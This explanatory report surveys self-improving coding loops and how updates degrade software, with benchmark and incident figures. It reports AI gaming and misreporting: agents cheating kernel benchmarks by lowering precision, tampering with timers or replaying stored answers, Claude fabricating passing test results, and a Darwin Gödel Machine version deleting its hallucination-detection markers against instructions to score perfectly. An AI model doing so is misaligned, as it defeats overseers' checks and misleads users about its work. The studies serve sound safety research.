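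Across three contests, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the organisers added KernelGuard. Because the figures compare two periods, changes in who took part or what they submitted could have contributed to the drop. Neither count includes hacks that nobody recognised.

Cheating was more common in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), where automatic checks and a language model rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5%. The most common form, found in 259 kernels, was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 kernels interfered with the timing functions, and 67 stored correct answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the speed test.

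### Current rates of open cheating

The newest models seem to cheat openly much less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a late-2026 benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate of any model tested, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, while several models from other companies had rates of 10% or more.

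Anthropic also found a low rate of cheating in a study where Claude agents tried to reduce deception and other faults in language models. Digital Trends reports that the company monitored 1,601 research runs and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). This rate is not directly comparable with Gray Swan's because an agent could make many attempts in one run (more than 150 in one example), and the 39 include only runs in which monitoring detected cheating.

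The rate of reward hacking also depends on what researchers count and what the agent can access. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by the coding tool company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers hid the project's history and restricted internet access.

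A low exploit rate per attempt can still be a problem in an update loop, because the loop makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. If a model exploits the test in 0.8% of its proposals, independently each time, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 proposals is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the exploit gets the best score and no other check removes it, the loop will keep it.

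A model that never cheats can still write overfitted code. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote kernels for AMD chips and could see several input sizes while they worked. When the agents improved existing kernels, most of the gains carried over to new sizes. When they wrote kernels from scratch, most set-ups passed nearly all the visible tests, but correctness dropped substantially on new sizes because the code often relied on the sizes the agents had seen. A monitor that looks for tampering would probably not flag these kernels.

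Results can also fail to transfer when agents develop a research method instead of a program. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. On small open models, they recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak and the strong model, compared with 23% for two human researchers. According to The Decoder, the advantage disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on its production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Testing on a second model before the final choice might have predicted this failure, which a count of cheating runs could not have done.

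## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that edit their own code

In most of the loops described so far, the program being improved has no effect on how the language model works in the next round. A coding agent can also edit the scaffold it runs on. If an edit makes it a better programmer, it should get better at making further edits. But an edit can remove a useful tool or a safety check, and later versions may inherit the loss.

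### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the best-known system of this kind. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving mathematically that the change will increase its expected success at a stated goal. Such proofs are infeasible for most realistic changes. For example, whether a new search tool helps a coding agent depends on how the agent's language model happens to use it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change on programming tasks.

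The language model stays fixed, and the agents edit only their scaffold, which is a folder of Python code. The first version is deliberately basic. It can run commands, and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an *archive* of earlier versions.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
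3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tries the new version on ten programming tasks. Versions that do well enough get more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest.
5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new version does not have to beat its parent, so this acceptance rule is much looser than the ones in earlier sections. The score matters later, when the system picks parents. If a version solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

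1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that the system has not yet built on. A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the second version. The agents cannot edit the archive, this formula or the tests.

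### What it gained

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI later audited, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed model. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks.

The Polyglot scores come from the small set of tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A smaller gain is expected because the search picked the best of about 80 versions on 50 tasks, but the score still more than doubled. The improvement came from ordinary engineering changes, such as letting the agents view selected lines of a file, replace a single piece of text, and attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

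Three comparison runs each removed or changed one part of the system. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the best version.

| How the loop worked | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent made every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best version was always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The latest working version was always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

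In the second row, agents still got better at solving tasks, but the agent making the edits did not improve. This run gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better edits, therefore explains at most about a third of the full system's gain on that benchmark.

The archive is probably less important than the last row suggests, because the loop in that row kept every new version that worked, even if its score had fallen. Always editing the best version is closer to an ordinary loop with an incumbent, and the full system beat that by 10 and 8 points. The full system's best SWE-bench agent descends from two versions that scored lower than their parents, and an ordinary acceptance rule would have discarded both. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points,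 so its result there is repeatable. Zhang and colleagues report no repeats for the comparison runs. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

### Whether the gains transfer

A scaffold can overfit both the benchmark and the language model it uses. Overfitting the benchmark was an obvious risk because o1 received the hidden tests for each failed task and could have suggested hard-coding the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. They also tested the best scaffolds with models and benchmarks that the search had not used.

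| Scaffold selected on | Tested on | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
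| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The first three rows are strong evidence against pure overfitting. A scaffold selected only on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score by 14.7 points, almost as much as the 16.5 points from the scaffold selected on Polyglot. In another test, a scaffold selected only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one selected on tasks in all the languages.

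Zhang and colleagues count the last two rows as evidence of transfer between models, but these rows are much weaker than the others, with gains of just over one point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more tasks with the first scaffold than o3-mini did with the evolved one. The evolved scaffold may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

Transfer between models also proved unreliable in a larger study. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran 105 experiments in which a coding agent tried to improve another agent's scaffold. The coding agent could run eight full evaluations, and the researchers used separate tasks to choose the best version and to measure its final score. The best set-ups raised scores by an average of 8% to 9% on three tool-use benchmarks, but scores barely improved on two reasoning benchmarks. Ursekar and colleagues call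 generalisation across models "fragile". They also found that the coding agents rewrote prompts far more often than they changed the program's structure. This may partly explain the fragility, since wording that suits one model may not suit another.

### Whether a high score marks a good parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also make better edits to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For SICA, another self-editing agent, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score therefore explains only about 7% to 19% of the variation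 in its best descendant's score.

They instead judge an agent by the combined results of its whole family. Suppose agent A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 15 each, while agent B solves 18 and its three children solve 27 each. A has the higher score, but its family has solved 69 of 240 tasks (29%) and B's has solved 99 of 240 (41%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. The system's family scores correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63 after the researchers excluded the results most directly tied to the outcome. But a new agent has no descendants yet, so the system can judge it only by its own score.

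Better parents modestly improved the final result. With 800 task evaluations each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The reduction in computing time was clearer, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, although some of it came from running edits and tests in parallel.

Wang and colleagues also ran a larger search on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. The final agent solved one more of these unseen tasks than SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people, when both used the same language model.

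### Selecting changes without task scores

If repeated scoring encourages overfitting, one remedy is to stop scoring during the search. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried this in November with ELITE, a system in which no version attempts a benchmark task until the search is over. In each round, the language model proposes seven improvements and writes each into a separate copy of the same parent. It then reads all the working copies and combines compatible changes into one new version, which replaces the parent if it passes fixed checks that it compiles, runs and can call its tools.

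The table compares ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, which both selected versions using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. All three systems started from the same scaffold. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scaffold | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
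| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two systems that used scores gained more than 26 points on the tasks they used for selection and almost nothing on others. In 2025, by contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains had transferred between benchmarks. The contrast was milder with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on Verified and none on Polyglot, while ELITE gained about 9 and 11.

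These results look like overfitting, but a general improvement could also explain them. ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro without seeing any scores, and in one run its first accepted update raised the result from 60.0% to 81.7%. The first scaffold apparently had an easily fixed weakness that mattered on these tasks. A general fix for it could still make little difference on the other two benchmarks.

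A variant of ELITE offers a cleaner comparison. Like ordinary ELITE, it wrote seven separate copies, but it kept the one that scored best on 30 of the Pro tasks instead of combining them. It reached 91.7% on Pro, 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Its score was 6 points higher than ordinary ELITE's on Pro, the benchmark used for selection, but 3 points lower on Verified and 7 points lower on Polyglot. Overfitting would produce this pattern, though Ren and colleagues ran the variant only once.

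ELITE also cost less, at about $8 per search compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But without scores, the loop cannot detect when an update makes the agent worse. This happened twice in the run described above, and one of the seven initial edits, tested on its own afterwards, produced an agent that solved only 3.3% of the Pro tasks. The loop also needs its basic checks. Without them, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, compared with 62.7% for the first scaffold.

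### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 looks for improvements by following a prompt that the agents cannot change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable as well. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts, one that solves tasks and one that can edit the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

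On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system. The researchers also tried two tasks outside programming, with five runs of each method and separate test tasks. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewing agent. The first agent scored 0% only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. A hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' 71%.

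The other task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Copying a good reward for walking would not have worked, because it would not teach the robot to jump. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 for a standard reward that directly targets height.

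To test whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements in general, Zhang and colleagues took some that had evolved on these two tasks and gave them a new one, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editing part and let it produce 50 new agents. The original editing part achieved a median improvement of zero, and agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did little better. The evolved hyperagents achieved a substantial improvement, and in a further experiment the researchers traced nearly all of it to the editing part. Useful additions included a memory of earlier attempts and a record of how each version had performed.

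This is good evidence that a procedure for making improvements can itself improve and transfer. However, the first grading agent also scored zero because of its answer format, so some of the advantage may come from knowing how to fix the format. The experiments do not show what would happen if agents could edit the tests as well.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

An experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine gives a reason to keep the tests out of an agent's reach. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented tool results, such as writing that it had run the tests and they had all passed when it hadn't run anything. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues describe asking the system to reduce this behaviour.

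To detect invented results, the scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each version got a score from 0 to 2 based on three programming tasks. One version reached 1.67 by genuine means, such as removing claimed results from the text when no tool had run.

Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had deleted the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense. A Gödel machine with this score as its goal would have been allowed to make the same edit, because a proof that the edit raised the score would have been correct.

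The perfect score did not reveal the hack, which the researchers identified from the code edit that had produced the score. The archive stores each version with its parent, so they could trace the score to a few changed lines. It also still contained the version that scored 1.67 without the hack, which an ordinary loop would have replaced with the higher-scoring one. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such hacks were more frequent when it was visible. But the agents could still edit the code containing the markers that the checker relied on.

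### How cheaper programs lost their permission checks

A loop can also remove a safeguard without tampering with its own test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this in October with small programs that need permission to act and that control access to user sessions, files, tools and actions requiring a user's consent. Language models edited the programs repeatedly. The models and their editing procedure stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from the programs that the loop kept.

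Each run began with a correct program. In every round, the model wrote two new versions, and the loop kept the version with the lowest score that passed the tests. The score was the total for operations such as asking for consent (12 units) and carrying out the action (1 unit). The instructions always included a requirement to preserve the permission rules. A separate record of each program's actions showed whether it had done anything unauthorised, and a program that refused every request did not count as correct.

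For the first three rounds, the loop used only half of the test categories, leaving out changes such as withdrawn permission. From the fourth round, it used all of them. The table shows the results after 12 rounds with three open models. Each condition had 288 runs, 72 of them on consent.

| Condition | Unsafe consent programs, of 72 | Correct programs, of 288 | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
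| Edit the current version | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original version | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Use all tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

After just three rounds of editing the current version, only about 15% of the consent programs were still safe, while their costs had fallen by 71%. In 60 of the 61 cases where a program went from safe to unsafe, its cost also fell.

In one recorded example, a program receives four requests to publish something, and the user withdraws consent after the second. The faulty version asks for consent once, reuses the answer and publishes all four times, which uses 12 + 4 = 16 units. The repaired version asks every time and publishes only the first two, which uses 4 × 12 + 2 = 50 units. A test in which nobody withdraws consent would show only that the faulty version uses fewer units, so the regression stays silent until a test includes a withdrawal.

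The language models never changed during these runs, so an audit that looked only for retraining would have missed the losses. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) therefore argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that audits should also track changes to the scaffold, but they have not tested the idea experimentally.

### Why unsafe versions stayed in use

The full tests, used from the fourth round onward, detected the unsafe programs, but many kept running. The usual acceptance rule keeps the incumbent if it and both candidates fail. In a follow-up experiment, an unsafe program remained in use in 346 rounds after full testing had begun. In each of those rounds, all three programs had failed and the loop had kept the same code. Nearly all these cases came from Qwen3 Coder, the weakest of the three models in the follow-up, which had trouble writing a repair.

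The scores in an archive can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 searches using parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. After eight rounds, they introduced a new kind of permission. In half of the searches, this made one person's permission depend on another's, so withdrawing the second also cancelled the first. Programs that had saved an earlier decision and checked only the first person's record for changes did not detect the cancellation.

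When the system ranked programs by their old scores, 22 of the 48 searches still chose an unsafe program after 100 rounds. Each of the 22 chose the same program throughout, although the archive also contained a correct one. One unsafe program had a stored score of 0.108 but scored 0 under the new rules. The old score was accurate when the system measured it, but conditions had since changed.

These searches used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores. The researchers supplied the tests and the step that chose which program to run, so the results do not show that the original coding agents lost safety checks.

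### What restored the permission checks

Rescoring the archive solved most of the problem. The researchers took the 48 searches at round 20 and continued each one to round 60, once with the old scores and once with updated scores. With the old scores, 22 of the 48 final programs were unsafe and only seven were fully correct. With updated scores, all 48 were correct on the same tests. On further tests with new combinations of events, three of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. In one of the three, a check on one request made the program treat its saved decision on another request as up to date.

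The check has to apply to the program that is running. In a related experiment with 72 searches, requiring parents to pass the new tests left 22 unsafe programs in use, the same number as with no new checks. Requiring the running program to pass the new tests reduced the number to zero.

A loop also needs a rule for rounds in which no candidate passes. In 14 such cases, keeping the current program always left an unsafe one running, while reverting to the original restored safety each time. Reverting is only an option if the original also passes the current tests. In another experiment, a new requirement invalidated every stored program, including the original, and the only safe option was to pause. The pauses were short, as 23 of the 24 searches produced a working repair in one round and the other took two.

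Which code the models edited mattered mainly for the weaker ones. Of 42 unsafe programs, the three open models left 14 unsafe after six rounds when they edited the faulty code, but only one when they edited the original. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired almost all of them either way.

Full testing from the start prevented all the losses and cut running costs by 43%, not counting the cost of testing. If a program runs only one batch of work before the next update, testing costs more than it saves. If each version runs 100 batches, the total cost, including testing, is about 63% of the original program's.

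These results come from small programs with precisely defined rules, and the same effect did not appear in a more realistic experiment in the same study. Zhang and colleagues had language models improve customer-service agents for airlines and retailers by editing the agents' notes and choosing which parts of a conversation the agents see. They then tested whether the agents would still propose a change after a customer had withdrawn permission for it. The agents did so in 63 of 672 tests before any edits and in 57 after six rounds of edits.

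## Updates that broke working software unnoticed

An update can break more than a permission check. Any change to a working program may damage an unrelated feature, and a program that agents maintain for months may go through hundreds of changes. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents cause such damage. In live services, the best-documented cases come from changes made by people, not by automatic loops. These cases show how faults get past tests, but not how often self-updating systems introduce them.

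### How often agents break what already worked

Developers look for this damage by rerunning a project's old tests after each change. The SWE-bench software does this too, but its leaderboards don't show the results, as *TDAD* (2026) points out. *TensorBench* (2026) reports such results for agents that extend a framework for numerical computing. Between 16.1% and 36.7% of each agent's patches broke at least one existing test. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have seen an improvement, but its patches broke old tests more often (36.7%, compared with 28.1%).

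In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code it left after the previous request, and never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests. Depending on the model, the agent's changes for a later request broke a test that had passed before in 23% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 43% of attempts.

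If every request carries the same independent risk, these figures imply that about 1% to 3% of requests break something. That is far below the rates in TensorBench, perhaps because many of the projects in BOBA are small, while every TensorBench task changes the same framework.

Earlier models did worse on longer project histories. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, which covered 233 days of a project's development on average. The agents had up to 20 rounds to bring the old code up to the later version. Most models avoided breaking any passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

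### Whether the damage accumulates

In BOBA, agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains passed every test after the last request. Independent failures would explain much of that drop. An agent with a 5% chance of failing each request, regardless of earlier results, has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 in a row. In practice, just under 40% of attempts had no missed request and no broken test. Therefore, a low completion rate over a long chain does not show that earlier edits made later ones harder.

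*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 projects whose requirements changed over 5 to 15 rounds. The pass rate, counting the best of four attempts, fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5. But each attempt ended at its first failure and scored zero for all later rounds, so the rate could have fallen even if earlier edits had done no harm. Most failures came from new requirements that the agent had missed. Regressions made up 18.2% of the strongest agents' failures in advanced rounds.

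The trend in SWE-CI is also weak. Regressions became more frequent as work progressed for 12 of the 20 models, but 20 coin tosses would give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression affected fewer tests as work progressed.

BOBA provides better evidence because its chains continue after a failure. The table shows the percentage of requests that agents completed, grouped by how many earlier requests were still failing.

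| Model | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 |

Part of this decline could be due to difficult requests clustering in the same projects. According to *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), a later result in a sequence reflects both the difficulty of the task and the code it starts from. To separate the two, Cuadron and Gupta had agents redo the requests that followed a mistake, starting from the human developers' code instead. The failure rate was 9 to 19 points lower, so unrepaired mistakes do make later work harder.

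When all earlier requests had passed their tests, agents did only about one point worse building on their own code than on the developers' code.

Mistakes also tended to persist, with only 14% to 33% of failed tests ever passing again. Review by another agent would have helped little, because the reviewers' verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Telling the agent once that verification had failed and letting it attempt one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of attempts with a regression by 3 to 9 points, since each repair can itself break something.

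Other studies also found repairs difficult. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents recovered only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions, even though they were told when they had failed a stated requirement. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents kept adding features, but early bugs spread to dependent tasks and eventually stalled the work.

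### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

An agent's scaffold is also software that keeps changing. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source scaffold, while keeping the language model fixed. Qwen Code's developers, not an automatic loop, decided what went into each release.

Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The share solved ranged from 23% to 39% with no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

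Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in score to the scaffold because the two runs of each release mostly agreed. But the runs still disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which is typically enough to shift a release's score by about 2.5 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the full 16-point range, but it may explain a difference of a few points between neighbouring releases.

The rise in token use is clearer. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the tools' output is presented to the model. These changes passed every automatic check in the project, as did every other code change that the researchers found had caused a degradation. The checks tested whether the scaffold's code worked, but not how well the agent solved tasks or how many tokens it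 used.

### Faults in Claude that users noticed first

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of updates that made Claude worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026. People at the company chose and released these changes.

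| Change | Date released | Time until fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 days |
| A faulty setting produced stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 8 days |
| New code for choosing the next token | 25–26 August 2025 | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 34 days |
| Old reasoning deleted after a break | 26 March 2026 | 15 days |
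| A prompt asked for shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 4 days |

The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A user who got the wrong server once was likely to get it again, so some people had persistent problems while others saw none.

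In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most likely next token. In August 2025, they rewrote the code for choosing tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a compiler, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and settings.

Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and an initial release to small groups. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. The number and persistence of the reports led it to investigate late in the month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

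The deletion bug in 2026 got past even more checks. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once to save computation. Instead, it did so on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic later used its models to review the change alongside the other relevant code, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

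The prompt included an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

The reduction in default reasoning was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly worse results. The company accepted this in return for faster answers, but misjudged what users wanted.

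### Disputed outages at Amazon

Reports about Amazon are weaker evidence because the company and the press disagree about the causes. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit its shopping site in one week, and one stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

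Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Even the *Financial Times* account describes engineers using AI tools, not an automatic loop.

These accounts omit which checks the changes had passed and how long the problems took to discover, so there is little evidence in them about why testing failed. A broken checkout is also much easier to notice than slightly worse answers from a language model.

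An earlier incident, in December 2025, interrupted a cost-tracking service in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. According to the *Financial Times* report, as summarised by The Decoder, AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

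### A higher score with 20 newly broken tasks

A rising score can hide newly broken tasks. If the old version passes 350 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 355, the new version may still fail some tasks that the old one passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 330 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 125 |

An update can raise a program's score on 500 tasks from 70% to 71% by fixing 25 tasks while breaking 20 that used to work. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the newly broken tasks *negative flips* and divides their number by the total number of tasks to get the negative flip rate, which is 4% here. If the 20 tasks include logging in and paying, the update could be a disaster despite the higher score. Developers can prevent this by rejecting any update that breaks an essential task.

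With a language-model agent, however, some flips are noise. The two runs of each Qwen Code release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, running an unchanged agent twice on 500 tasks would produce about 61 flips, more than the 45 in this example. Before blaming the update, a developer should run the 20 tasks several times with both versions. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, as a packing rule does, one run of each version is enough.

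### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

Small losses are also hard to detect because chance affects every score. Suppose that each version attempts its own random set of n tasks, and that their true pass rates are p₁ and p₂. The number of tasks needed per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula gives about 3,760 tasks per version. With 500 tasks per version, developers can reliably detect only a drop of about 8 points. Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

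The real requirement may be even higher. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps a lot, because tasks that are easy or hard for both no longer affect the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences task by task. Only tasks whose result changes provide evidence, so the number of tasks needed depends on how many the update breaks and how many it fixes. Each row in this table describes the same three-point drop.

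| Comparison | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | about 3,760 per version |
| Same tasks, 10% broken and 7% fixed | about 1,480 |
| Same tasks, 5% broken and 2% fixed | about 610 |

The coin-toss test described earlier works here too, since an update that does no overall harm should break no more tasks than it fixes. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact version of this test, McNemar's test, to check whether changes that make language models cheaper to run also reduce their accuracy. The test could detect drops as small as 0.3%.

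Repeating each task also helps when the agent's results vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. Averaging the repeated results can let researchers detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

Finding Claude Code's deletion bug required a session with a break of more than an hour. If none of the test sessions included one, better statistics would not have helped, and only a broader test or real use could have exposed the bug.

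### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

In a *staged release*, a company gives an update to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, then gradually expands the release. This limits the harm from a fault while exposing the update to conditions the tests didn't cover.

This method can detect even a fairly rare fault. Suppose 95% of requests normally succeed and an update makes a random 0.8% of requests fail. The success rate falls to about 94.2%, and by the formula above, detecting the drop takes about 14,000 requests from each group. A popular service can collect that many quickly, but it also has to know which requests succeeded. If it learns whether a request succeeded for only one in 1,000, because few users rate their answers, it needs about 14 million requests from each group.

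Staged release also works poorly when the small group differs from other users or the fault depends on something that happens later. Anthropic used small groups, but this did not stop the faults of 2025, and the routing problem became much worse only 24 days later, when another change increased the affected traffic. After the 2026 incidents, the company promised to have more of its staff use the public version. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual releases and *soak periods*, in which an update runs for a while before the release continues.

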